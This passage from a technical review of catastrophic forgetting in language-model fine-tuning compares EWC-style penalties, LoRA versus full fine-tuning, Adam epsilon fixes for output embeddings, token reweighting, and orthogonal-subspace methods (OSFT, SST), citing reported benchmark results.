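| Llama 8B, GSM8K | LaLoRA | 70.6 | 40.9 |

Weighting the penalty by importance raised scores by five or six points on GSM8K but made no difference on MATH, a harder set of problems that the 3B model mostly failed anyway. Picking the best settings after seeing the test results inflates the scores of both methods, and scores on the new task often varied by one to three points between runs.

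The measured gain also depends on the substitute data. Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance from the same three benchmarks they used to measure forgetting. Using only WinoGrande or only ARC-Challenge still reduced forgetting on all three, though using all of them worked best. But the benchmarks all consist of short commonsense or science questions, so the results don't show whether the penalty would also protect translation, code or safety behavior. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish importance estimates alongside their models' weights, after a privacy review. Users would then need no substitute data.

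### What the importance estimate misses

LaLoRA's estimate gives no importance to the weights in the A matrices. Of about 4.6 million adapter weights, 2,752,512 had an importance of exactly zero, which is the total number of weights in the A matrices (16 × 3,072 in each of 56 matrices). The importances are estimated before training, when B is zero. Changing A then has no effect on the model's output, so every gradient for A is zero. The penalty therefore restrains only B, even though changes to A can also affect old abilities once B has moved.

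EWC also treats each weight separately. Suppose the old loss is 5 × (w₁ − w₂)², which depends only on the difference between the two weights. Moving both from 0 to 1 leaves the old loss unchanged, but EWC adds a penalty of 10. Moving one from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to −1 raises the old loss by 20, but the EWC penalty is still 10. A full table of interactions between weights would fix this, but for 2 billion weights it would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries.

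Sliwa and colleagues tried a compromise called K-FAC, which approximates interactions between weights within each adapter matrix. It did slightly worse than treating the weights separately. They think this may be because, for a low-rank adapter, the extra detail largely reduces to a simpler pattern in the full weight matrix. Their result doesn't show whether interactions would matter in full-parameter training.

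### Penalizing changes to outputs

Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in what the model predicts and leaves the weights free to move:

total loss = new loss + β × KL(old model's predictions ‖ current predictions)

It needs no importance estimates, but a frozen copy of the old model has to process the same text during training. Developers without old data compute the penalty on the new text, where it works directly against learning. If new text continues with a certain word 90% of the time and the old model gave that word 10%, the total loss is lowest at

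(0.9 + β × 0.1) / (1 + β)

With β = 1, the model should settle at 50%. Marek and colleagues' KL penalty avoids much of this conflict because they applied it to text resembling the old training data.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) tested a penalty of this kind while training Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean. With β = 0.1, it prevented 96.5% of the forgetting but also 95.3% of the learning. The formula predicts a much milder effect, since the model in the example should still reach 83%. Perhaps their program averaged the two terms differently over tokens, which would make the penalty much stronger than the formula gives for β = 0.1. No strength of LwF penalty was useful in the web-crawl experiments either.

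### Forgetting in the vectors of unused tokens

Han and colleagues argue that penalties on all weights miss where much of the damage occurs. A language model summarizes the text so far as a vector h and stores one vector for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's output embedding. The dot product of the two gives the token's score. During training, the gradient for the embedding of token t is

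(p_t − 1) × h if t is the correct next token, and p_t × h otherwise

where p_t is the token's predicted probability. A token that never appears in the new text only ever receives the second gradient. When a model trains on Korean, each step slightly lowers the scores of many unused English tokens, and nothing pushes them back up.

These gradients are tiny, but the Adam optimizer enlarges their effect. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant, epsilon. For a gradient of steady sign and size g, the update is roughly

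learning rate × g / (g + epsilon)

When g is 5 × 10⁻⁸ and epsilon is at its default of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves at 83% of the full learning rate, almost as fast as a weight with a gradient a thousand times larger. Raising epsilon to 10⁻⁴ cuts this to 0.05%. Han and colleagues propose this change only for the output embeddings. The change requires no old data, extra memory or extra computation.

Researchers froze one group of weights at a time during Korean training to find which weight changes caused the forgetting. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, without reducing learning. Freezing the same number of weights in the attention and feed-forward layers prevented 0.4% to 12.3%.

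They then raised epsilon in eight models from four families, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, each trained on 40 million tokens of Korean. Forgetting, measured as the average rise in loss on English and code, fell by 39.4% to 67.9% in seven of them. They left the smallest model out of this range because its training collapsed at the learning rate that was otherwise best for learning Korean. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, they also compared the change with other methods that need no old data:

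| Method | Forgetting prevented | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher epsilon for output embeddings | 69.5% | +0.4% |
| Equal penalty on all weights, λ = 30 | 29.3% | −4.4% |
| Equal penalty on all weights, λ = 100 | 64.3% | −15.4% |
| Constant low learning rate | 98.8% | −53.8% |

The fix depends on the new text lacking much of the old text's vocabulary. It prevented only 6% to 15% of the forgetting in three models fine-tuned on English instructions, compared with 30% to 43% for Korean instructions. Developers can check for this before training by counting how often the tokens of their old text, or a substitute for it, appear in the new text. This count correctly ranked mathematics, code and Korean by how much forgetting they caused in each of three models, but it did not reliably predict the amount across different models.

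Even with the fix, a lot of forgetting can remain. OLMo-2-1B's loss on old text still rose by 0.69 nats, which doubles its perplexity. For Pythia-410M, the fix reduced forgetting by an average of 43.8% over three runs but only 32.7% over six, which is below the published range and came with a 7% loss in learning. Most of the evidence is loss on text. The one check on question benchmarks used mathematics as the new data, 1% replay, and an epsilon smaller than in the other tests but still above the default. Pythia-6.9B's average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.7% with the default epsilon and to 65.4% with the higher one.

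The study is a single preprint from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat it. It also leaves out EWC, on the grounds that estimating importance requires the original data, but the Gemma and LaLoRA experiments both used public benchmarks instead. Importances estimated from ordinary English text might well protect the same English embeddings, and a direct comparison would take little compute on models of this size.

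## LoRA against full fine-tuning: what each learns and forgets

Because LoRA trains only a small correction to frozen weights, developers often expect it to forget less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) tested this on Llama 2. LoRA kept much more of the model's old ability when the new data was code, but the two methods kept nearly the same amount when it was mathematics. LoRA also usually learned less, and the two methods used different learning rates in most runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction in forgetting comes from LoRA itself.

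### How the correction works

LoRA's two adapter matrices, B and A, change a frozen weight matrix W as follows:

new W = W + (α/r) × BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the correction. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 weights, 0.8% as many as W. At rank 256, they have 2.1 million, or 12.5%.

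The product BA has as many entries as W, so LoRA can alter every weight, but not independently. Each unit of rank detects one pattern in a layer's input and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. A low rank therefore limits the number of different changes training can make, but not their size. Even a rank-1 correction can disrupt a model if α or the learning rate is too high.

Most developers choose LoRA because it needs less memory and computation than full fine-tuning. Training with Adam requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every trained weight, and LoRA trains only the adapter's weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that a LoRA training step takes slightly more than two thirds as much arithmetic as a full fine-tuning step, because LoRA never computes the gradient of W. However, Biderman and colleagues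 found that LoRA tended to run more slowly than full fine-tuning with standard software and equal batch sizes.

### Llama 2 on code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues trained the Llama-2-7B base model on four datasets. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of either Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning, they used 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers or 103 million tokens of math problems with worked solutions, and repeated each dataset up to 16 times. They applied LoRA to all the attention and feed-forward matrices, at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

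They measured learning on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in which the model's code has to pass every test. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. Each cell in the table gives the score on the new skill and then this average, both in percent.

| Training | Full | Rank 256 | Rank 64 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 26.3 / 54.5 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 19.6 / 62.6 | 16.2 / 63.5 |
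| Math pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 29.3 / 61.8 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 16.3 / 62.7 | 15.8 / 63.7 |
| Code instructions, 4 epochs | 47.0 / 51.2 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 41.7 / 63.2 | 35.8 / 65.2 |
| Math instructions, 4 epochs | 64.2 / 59.0 | 62.5 / 59.9 | 62.4 / 60.8 | 58.0 / 61.6 |

The original model probably scored about 65% on the old benchmarks, as the LoRA models did early in training. The rank-16 LoRA model kept nearly all of that performance during math pretraining but learned almost nothing, scoring 15.8% on GSM8K compared with the original model's 14.5%.

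Comparing the methods after the same amount of training therefore exaggerates how much less LoRA forgets in code pretraining. Full fine-tuning reached 21.8% on HumanEval after 4 billion tokens, when it scored 59.9% on the old benchmarks. LoRA at rank 256 needed all 20 billion tokens to reach 22.4%, and then scored 61.7% on the old benchmarks. The gap on the old benchmarks is 1.8 points at roughly equal programming skill, compared with 7.2 points after equal training.

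In math pretraining, full fine-tuning had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. After 4 billion tokens, it scored 22.4% on GSM8K, higher than any LoRA model reached during pretraining, and 62.9% on the old benchmarks. It was also slightly ahead on math instructions, scoring 64.1% on GSM8K and 59.9% on the old benchmarks after two epochs. LoRA at rank 256 matched that old-benchmark score after four epochs but scored 62.5% on GSM8K.

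LoRA's clear advantage was in training on programming instructions. Full fine-tuning needed eight epochs to match the HumanEval score of about 50% that LoRA reached at rank 256, and by then its average on the old benchmarks had dropped to 44.6%, compared with 63.1% for LoRA. Biderman and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning with weight decay or with attention dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention calculation during training, but neither reduced forgetting.

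LoRA also preserved more variety in the model's answers than full fine-tuning did. When Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem, the original model produced the most distinct solutions, followed by the LoRA model and then the fully fine-tuned one. But they counted any difference in the text, so two copies of the same program with different spacing would count as distinct.

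### How much an adapter can learn

Full fine-tuning makes updates that are not low-rank, which may explain why LoRA learned less. Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by strength. In code pretraining, even after only 250 million tokens, it took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA rank provides to account for 90% of the variation in the update. They acknowledge that a lower-rank update might work equally well, since full fine-tuning is not designed to find one.

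Thinking Machines found that LoRA can often match full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning data, at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. High-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning if the adapters covered all layers and the dataset was not too large for them. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with as many trainable weights. LoRA also fell behind full fine-tuning in some tests with large batches, whatever its rank.

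Thinking Machines roughly estimates whether a dataset fits in a LoRA adapter by assuming that each weight stores 2 bits, the low end of the range Marek and colleagues cite, and that memorizing a typical text takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 700 million weights, so it could hold about 1.4 billion bits. Twenty billion tokens of code would need around 14 times as much, which is consistent with LoRA's weak results in continued pretraining.

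The estimate is less accurate for smaller datasets. A rank-16 adapter for the same model could hold about 88 million bits, enough for the 73 million tokens of programming instructions. Yet on Llama 2, which is similar in size, a rank-16 adapter trained on that data scored 14 points lower than a rank-256 adapter. The estimate can also be too pessimistic, because a model doesn't have to memorize its training text to learn something useful from it. In experiments by Öncel and colleagues, a rank-256 adapter trained on billions of tokens of text from after the model's training cutoff answered news questions almost as well as a fully fine-tuned model.

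Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity than supervised fine-tuning, because a single score at the end of an answer carries only about one bit of information. Thinking Machines trained a model on 10,000 math problems with 32 answers each, which provided about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, mlsquare's small replication on Qwen3-4B, found about the same ratio. These experiments measured only learning, so they don't show whether LoRA still forgets less when it learns as much as full fine-tuning.

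### Forgetting when both methods learn equally well

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared models that had learned a task about equally well. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on six classification tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, for example, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy and rank-8 LoRA 87.0%. On all six tasks, LoRA worsened the model's predictions of its pretraining text less than full fine-tuning did, so learning less is not the only reason that LoRA forgets less.

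But LoRA's advantage depended on the settings. LoRA forgot more when α stayed at 8 than when it was twice the rank, and at high learning rates it forgot more than full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new task was similar in all these cases, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the extra forgetting.

Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call intruder dimensions. They compared the strongest directions in each weight matrix before and after training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. An intruder dimension is a direction in the fine-tuned matrix whose similarity to every direction in the original matrix falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, a new vector can have a similarity as low as 1/64 to all the original directions at once.

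Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing directions in each weight matrix slightly, and almost none of the ten strongest directions were new. LoRA often added new directions, called intruders, that were as strong as the most important original ones. Intruders became rarer at high ranks, and a math model trained with LoRA at rank 2,048 had none among its strongest directions.

Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more. The rank correlation was 0.97 across RoBERTa checkpoints and 0.59 across the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues trained. High learning rates increased both intruder dimensions and forgetting, so the correlation alone can't show that one causes the other.

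Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training and tested the models again. The table shows the results for two of the Llama 2 models trained on math problems. Both result columns show relative changes, so a 33% cut in forgetting means a third of the added loss on pretraining text disappeared.

| Rank | Strength left in the intruder | Forgetting | Accuracy on new task |
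|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50% | −25.2% | +1.8% |
| 256 | 30% | −33.3% | −0.1% |
| 16 | 70% | −28.2% | −2.7% |
| 16 | 30% | −46.5% | −15.0% |

At rank 256, greatly weakening the intruder dimensions did almost no harm to the new skill. At rank 16, the skill depended on them more, presumably because the adapter had few other directions in which to store it.

The experiment shows that intruder dimensions contribute to forgetting, but not that they contribute more than other parts of the update. For comparison, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened original directions of similar strength, which increased forgetting. This is unsurprising, because weakening an original direction damages the pretrained model, while weakening an intruder partly undoes the fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would remove an equally large part of the update that contains no intruders, much as Palit and colleagues compared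 removing an update's strongest direction with removing a random one.

### Learning rate as a rival explanation

A developer may be able to avoid much of the forgetting without LoRA by using a lower learning rate. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on specialist data at different learning rates and tested their general ability on benchmarks such as GSM8K and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. A lower rate prevented much of the decline in general ability, and performance on the specialist task was comparable.

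One possible reason is that, according to the curvature formula, a model forgets less when it reaches the same skill with smaller changes to its weights.

Learning rates may also explain part of the pattern that Biderman and colleagues found. The table compares full fine-tuning with rank-256 LoRA, and its last column gives LoRA's lead on the old benchmarks in percentage points. The last row comes from a further test on Tülu-v2-mix, an instruction dataset that includes conversations, science, mathematics and code.

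| Training | Rate, full | Rate, LoRA | LoRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | +7.2 |
| Code instructions, 4 epochs | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | +11.9 |
| Math pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | −0.2 |
| Math instructions, 4 epochs | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | +0.9 |
| Mixed instructions, 4 epochs | 0.000005 | 0.0001 | −0.3 |

LoRA had a large lead only in the two code runs, where its learning rate was at most twice the rate for full fine-tuning. In the other three runs, LoRA's learning rate was 4 to 20 times the full fine-tuning rate, and its lead was about a point or less. The run with the most forgetting also used the highest learning rate for full fine-tuning. All five LoRA runs used the same rank and α, so these learning-rate ratios can be compared with one another, but not directly with the tenfold ratio from Thinking Machines,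 which used a much smaller α at this rank.

The subject could explain the pattern instead. Python differs more from Llama 2's pretraining text than English mathematics does, so learning it may require larger changes to the model. Repeating full fine-tuning on the programming instructions at a lower learning rate would help separate the two explanations. When Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate, two others came within 10% of the top HumanEval score. If either was lower than the best rate, they could have used it and still scored nearly as well.

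How much less LoRA forgets can also depend on when training stops. On the mixed instructions, full fine-tuning scored 66.0% on the old benchmarks after two epochs, slightly more than any LoRA model. After six epochs, it had dropped to 62.1%, while LoRA at rank 16 scored 65.7%. Full fine-tuning reached its best overall results within the first two epochs, so a developer who stopped there would not have reduced forgetting by using LoRA.

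Lin and colleagues found that some general ability could still decline at a low learning rate, and that none of the methods they tried, including LoRA, removed the tradeoff entirely. Heavy losses remain common in recent experiments. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points. One model improved from 40.6% to 65.0% accuracy in mathematics but stopped following instructions about answer format. The size of the loss alone does not show whether a lower learning rate would have prevented it.

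### Training less on surprising tokens

Some tokens in a training answer change the model much more than others. The gradient on the correct token's score has a magnitude of 0.95 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.05, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. Lin and colleagues found that models already predicted most tokens in the training answers confidently, so a few low-probability tokens can supply much of the gradient.

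Their method, Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), gives low-probability tokens less weight in the loss. They report that it balanced specialist and general performance better than LoRA, a penalty on weight changes, or averaging the old and new models. They advise developers to lower the learning rate first and add TALR if they need a better balance. They also found that models tolerated a wider range of learning rates when the training answers were only labels. This may be because short answers contain fewer low-probability tokens.

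Another group got a similar result by limiting the updates from such tokens instead of reweighting them, which reduced forgetting on tasks unlike the training data by 11.5% compared with ordinary SFT (*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL*, 2026).

But surprising tokens may contain exactly what the developer wants to teach. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* proposes also considering the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.05 in two places. In the first, the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, and the entropy is 3.0 nats. In the second, it gives a single wrong token 0.95, and the entropy is 0.2 nats. A rule based on the correct token's probability alone treats the two cases alike. The entropy rule lets the model learn normally in the first case and reduces the gradient in the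 second, where training would overwrite a confident prediction.

In tests on mathematics, medicine and agent tasks, Qwen and GLM models with 4 to 32 billion weights forgot less with this method than with ordinary SFT and learned new tasks equally well. The method could be a poor choice for updating facts, though. If a company has replaced its chief executive, the model may be confident about the old name, and the entropy rule would preserve the answer that the developer wants to change.

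### Adding one adapter after another

LoRA's advantage can disappear when a developer updates the same model repeatedly. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in sequence. After each task, they merged the adapter into the model's weights and started a new one. Before each test, they retrained the small output layer for that task, so the scores reflect what the rest of the model retained.

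LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task. As training continued, LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at low ranks. With LoRA, each task added its own intruder dimensions, whereas full fine-tuning left the original directions largely intact. High-rank LoRA forgot more when α stayed at 8.

This evidence comes from one small model and one order of classification tasks, so it may not carry over to a large assistant. The learning rates also differed again, at 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00015 for rank 8. Shuttleworth and colleagues had already found that higher rates produce more intruders. A lower rate might have slowed the decline, although small rates made LoRA learn more slowly in their single-task tests.

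Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest keeping the adapters separate instead of adding them to the weights. The original model stays unchanged, and a server can hold many adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request. But the developer has to choose the right adapter every time, and no single adapter covers a request that needs two skills. Developers who need all the skills in one model can try to confine each new adapter to directions that the earlier ones did not use.

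## Keeping updates out of protected directions and layers

Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT) blocks weight changes along the directions that seem to matter most to a model's old abilities. Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, introduced the method, and the software company Red Hat, where several of them work, now includes it in its training tools. OSFT relies on gradient projection, which subtracts from a gradient the part that lies along a protected direction. For a gradient g and a protected direction v of length 1,

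projected gradient = g − (g · v) × v

If the gradient g is (3, 4) and the protected direction v is (1, 0), their dot product is 3, and subtracting 3v from g leaves the projected gradient (0, 4). A step along it changes only the second weight, so it causes no forgetting if the old loss depends only on the first. Projection prevents any change to the first weight here, whereas EWC would only penalize it.

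Earlier projection methods needed old data to find the directions to protect. Gradient projection memory, for example, derives them from a network's internal activations on each old task, and its storage grows with every task. OSFT takes the directions from the weight matrices, so it can protect a model whose pretraining data is not public.

### How OSFT decides what to freeze

Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

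W = sum of σ_i × u_i v_iᵀ

Each part measures how much of the input lies along the direction v_i, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ_i, and adds the result to the output along u_i. Nayak and colleagues assume that parts with large singular values hold the old knowledge and that parts with small ones are nearly unused. For each new task, they:

1. Factor every attention and feed-forward matrix in this way.
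2. Choose what share of the largest parts to freeze in each matrix.
3. Train on the new task, projecting each gradient away from the frozen parts.
4. Factor the updated matrices again before the next task.

They propose two ways to choose the share. One gives each layer an importance score, which is the cosine similarity between its inputs and outputs on about 500 examples from the previous task, scaled so that the average layer scores 1. They reason that a layer that mostly passes its input along is easy to disrupt. With the default settings,

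share frozen = 0.1 + importance × (0.8 − 0.1)

Setting the fraction by layer importance freezes 80% of the directions in a layer of average importance and 66% in a layer with an importance of 0.8. The alternative is a fixed schedule that freezes (i − 1)/n of the directions before task i in a series of n. The schedule needs no old examples, but the developer has to know the number of tasks in advance.

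The share has a large effect on accuracy. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, reports tests with Llama 2 7B on a short series of text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 79.6% with the default settings of 0.1 and 0.8, 51.5% with both settings halved, and 48.0% with them raised to 0.7 and 1.0. Freezing the large parts without the projection gave only 31.2%, because the trainable parts drifted into the protected directions.

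### Results on task sequences

O-LoRA, a 2023 method now used mainly as a baseline, is the closest competitor in these tests. It trains a separate LoRA adapter for each task and penalizes overlap between the new adapter's directions and those of earlier adapters. This protects what the earlier adapters learned, but it does not identify which directions the original model relies on.

T5-Large, an older and much smaller model, was trained on 15 language-understanding tasks in sequence. Its final average accuracy was 71.3% with OSFT, 69.6% with O-LoRA, 54.2% with replay, 45.1% with EWC and 7.4% with plain fine-tuning. Training on all the tasks together gave 76.5%. On a shorter benchmark, OSFT reached 75.9% and O-LoRA 75.8%. The paper describes that benchmark as having five tasks, but the sequences it lists contain four.

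With Llama-2-7B-Chat, OSFT had a larger lead on TRACE, the sequence of eight harder tasks described earlier. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two by adding seven eighths of the average loss back to the final score. The fraction is seven eighths because the model has had no chance to forget the last of the eight tasks.

| Method | Final average | Backward transfer | Average right after each task |
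|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 23.0 | −8.3 | 30 |
| LoRA, one task after another | 9.2 | −24.6 | 31 |
| O-LoRA | 41.3 | −6.2 | 47 |
| OSFT | 48.4 | −7.1 | 55 |
| Separate model for each task | 57.6 | – | 58 |

OSFT forgot slightly more than O-LoRA and only slightly less than plain fine-tuning. Almost all of its 25-point lead over plain fine-tuning comes from learning the tasks better initially. The plain baseline averaged about 30% immediately after training, compared with 58% for separately trained models, so it learned poorly as well as forgetting. Better settings might have narrowed the gap.

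The 2025 version of the paper prints 7.1 and 6.2 without minus signs, which would mean that later training improved earlier tasks. The 2026 version corrects this, but a July 2026 guide from Red Hat still claims that OSFT "slightly improved earlier tasks".

Outside the eight tasks, the model's score fell from 26.1% to 7.7% on GSM8K and from 40.2% to 34.2% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It rose by about a point on MMLU and from 23.5% to 35.8% on a test of questions in several languages. Nayak and colleagues note that models trained with other methods also lose mathematical reasoning on TRACE, and they suggest adding worked reasoning to the training data.

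The freezing schedule may have contributed to the loss. Nayak and colleagues report that about 56% of the directions were trainable on average across the eight tasks. The fixed schedule would give an average of 56.25% (the mean of 8/8, 7/8 and so on down to 1/8), while the default importance settings would leave only about 20% trainable. If they used the fixed schedule, OSFT did not protect the original model during the first task, because nothing was frozen.

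With Training Hub, Red Hat's open-source library, developers instead set the trainable share directly, and Red Hat's guide suggests 30%. According to the guide's *Chapter 5. Train the model by using your prepared data*, OSFT uses roughly 3r times as much memory as ordinary fine-tuning, where r is the trainable share. OSFT therefore saves about a tenth of the memory at a 30% share, but uses more memory than ordinary fine-tuning when the share is above a third.

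### Gaps in the protection

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, argue that OSFT leaves many harmful changes open. They are promoting a rival method, but their main objection follows from OSFT's own formula. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and protect the part that reads the first input and writes to the first output. Suppose training proposes this change to the matrix:

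| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 3 | 4 |
| To output 2 | 5 | 6 |

OSFT's formula removes only the 3 and leaves the 5, so an old input of (1, 0) now produces an extra 5 in the second output. To leave the protected part untouched, the projection also has to remove the 4 and the 5. In a square matrix with 80% of its directions frozen, OSFT's formula allows 36% of the possible changes (1 − 0.8²), and the stricter projection allows 4% (0.2²).

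The 2026 version of OSFT also describes an implementation that trains the small parts as separate factors and keeps each factor perpendicular to the frozen ones. That would close this gap if the factors stayed perpendicular, but they may not under Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately. For example, if the protected direction is (1, 1, 1), the projected gradient could be (2, −1, −1), whose dot product with it is zero. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same distance, so the update becomes proportional to (1, −1, −1). Its dot product with the protected direction is −1, so part of the update lies along that direction again.

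Chavan and colleagues measured this leak by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight short sentences while protecting 99% of the directions in each matrix. When they projected gradients before Adam, 69% of the final weight change lay outside the permitted space, even with the stricter projection. Loss on four unrelated sentences rose by 0.72 nats, compared with 13.0 for unrestricted training. When they instead projected Adam's full step, nothing leaked and the loss rose by 0.13 nats.

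The leak does not fully explain the rise in loss. A third variant projected both the gradient before Adam and the weight change after it. It also had no leak, yet loss rose by 3.28 nats, more than in the leaking version. Chavan and colleagues think Adam's step sizes were wrong because they were computed from only the projected gradients.

Their own method, subspace tuning (SST), projects the finished step and protects 99% of the directions. They compared it with OSFT on Qwen3-8B, training separate copies on science, finance, pathology and medicine. The table gives percentages averaged over the four subjects. "Old abilities" is the average of five benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction-following.

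| Method | New subject | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| OSFT | 77.9 | 54.9 |
| SST | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| SST, directions recomputed every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

OSFT prevented less than half of the forgetting here. SST prevented nearly all of it, but the averages don't show how little the model learned in two subjects. After SST, its scores fell from 78.3% to 77.3% in pathology and from 74.8% to 72.4% in medicine. Recomputing the protected directions every 10 steps raised those scores to 82.1% and 76.6%, but old abilities dropped by about nine points in each case. Science was the only subject in which SST brought a large gain with almost no loss of old abilities.

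Chavan and colleagues took OSFT's settings from its paper and did not tune them for the new data. They used one learning rate, 0.00005, for both plain fine-tuning and SST. In another test on the finance data, plain fine-tuning reached the best individual scores on the new subject at a lower learning rate. They acknowledge that a fully tuned comparison is still needed, so the size of SST's advantage is uncertain.

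### Do small singular values mark unused capacity?

Nayak and colleagues tested their central assumption by deleting the smallest directions from individual matrices in Granite 8B, an open model from IBM, and rerunning six benchmarks. Deleting 99% of the directions in one feed-forward matrix didn't lower the average score. But for one type of attention matrix, deleting just the smallest 10% lowered the average in 9 of 12 tests. These counts don't show how large the drops were, and each test changed only one matrix, so the tests don't show the effect of changing them all at once.

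Deleting a small part also changes the output less than training it can. If σ is 0.1, deleting the part removes at most a tenth of the input's component along v. Training can raise σ to 10, and any old input with a component along v would then produce a large unwanted output. The assumption therefore also requires that old inputs almost never have a component along the free directions.

To check this, Nayak and colleagues ran data from an old task through one Granite matrix and measured the input along each direction without multiplying by σ. The three strongest directions had values of 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8, and the values kept falling after that. Thousands of small values can still add up. If 4,000 directions had a value of 0.5 each, their combined length would be 0.5 × √4,000, or about 32, which is more than the second-strongest direction's 18.1. They also used a standard statistical test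 to separate signal from noise in Granite's singular values, and found no unused directions in any matrix. They attribute this to the test's assumption that a matrix's entries are independent, which isn't true of trained weights.

The SST experiments give some support to the idea of spare capacity. On the finance data, old abilities held up better as Chavan and colleagues protected more directions. Larger models also tended to lose less, as one would expect if they have more spare capacity. After five passes over the science data, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights lost 8.0 points of old ability, the 4-billion model lost 3.6, and the 8- and 14-billion models each lost 0.9.

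Results for another model contradict it. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to use software tools, its instruction-following score fell by 25.8 points with plain fine-tuning and by only 1.1 with SST. But its score on HellaSwag, the sentence-continuation test, fell by 15.0 points with SST and only 6.2 without it. The model's HellaSwag performance evidently depended partly on weights that SST left free to change.

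SST may also succeed partly because it permits so few changes. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, protecting 99% leaves 41 free directions on each side, or 41² = 1,681 adjustable numbers at any one time, while a rank-1 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has 8,192. Feed-forward matrices, which are not square, leave more numbers adjustable under SST. Restricting training to 41 randomly chosen directions would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the weakest ones. Chavan and colleagues also left the token embeddings unrestricted, so the model could have learned some of the new material there.

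### Running out of free directions

Under OSFT's fixed schedule, the free space shrinks with every task. The last of eight tasks gets an eighth of the directions, and the last of 100 gets 1%. Chavan and colleagues found that 1% was too little for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could not learn their science data until they freed 10%. O-LoRA has a similar limit, since 256 adapters of rank 16 would use up all 4,096 input directions of a layer.

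A developer can avoid running out of free directions by freeing the same share before every update. However, later updates may then overwrite earlier ones, because what the model learned in the weak directions is protected next time only if training made those directions strong enough to rank among the frozen ones. Recomputing the directions during training has the same drawback, because a direction that was protected at the start can later become free.

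Nayak and colleagues warned in 2025 that budgets fixed in advance could hinder learning over long series of tasks. So far, OSFT has been tested on at most 15 tasks, using the small T5 model, and SST on two or three. One SST test trained Qwen3-8B on finance, pathology and science in turn. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 28 points in pathology and 18 in science while the model trained on finance, and the finance score later fell by 9 points. With SST, all three scores stayed much closer to their best levels. This is encouraging for developers planning a few updates, but results from a short series can mislead, as those from the first ten months of the web-crawl experiments did.

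### Adding or selecting layers

Another way to create free space is to enlarge the model. LLaMA Pro, a 2024 design now mostly of historical interest, inserted copies of existing transformer blocks (each an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer) into Llama 2. Each block adds its output to the signal passing through the model. The copies' final matrices were set to zero, so they added nothing at first and the enlarged model started out behaving exactly like the old one. Training on code and mathematics then changed only the new blocks.

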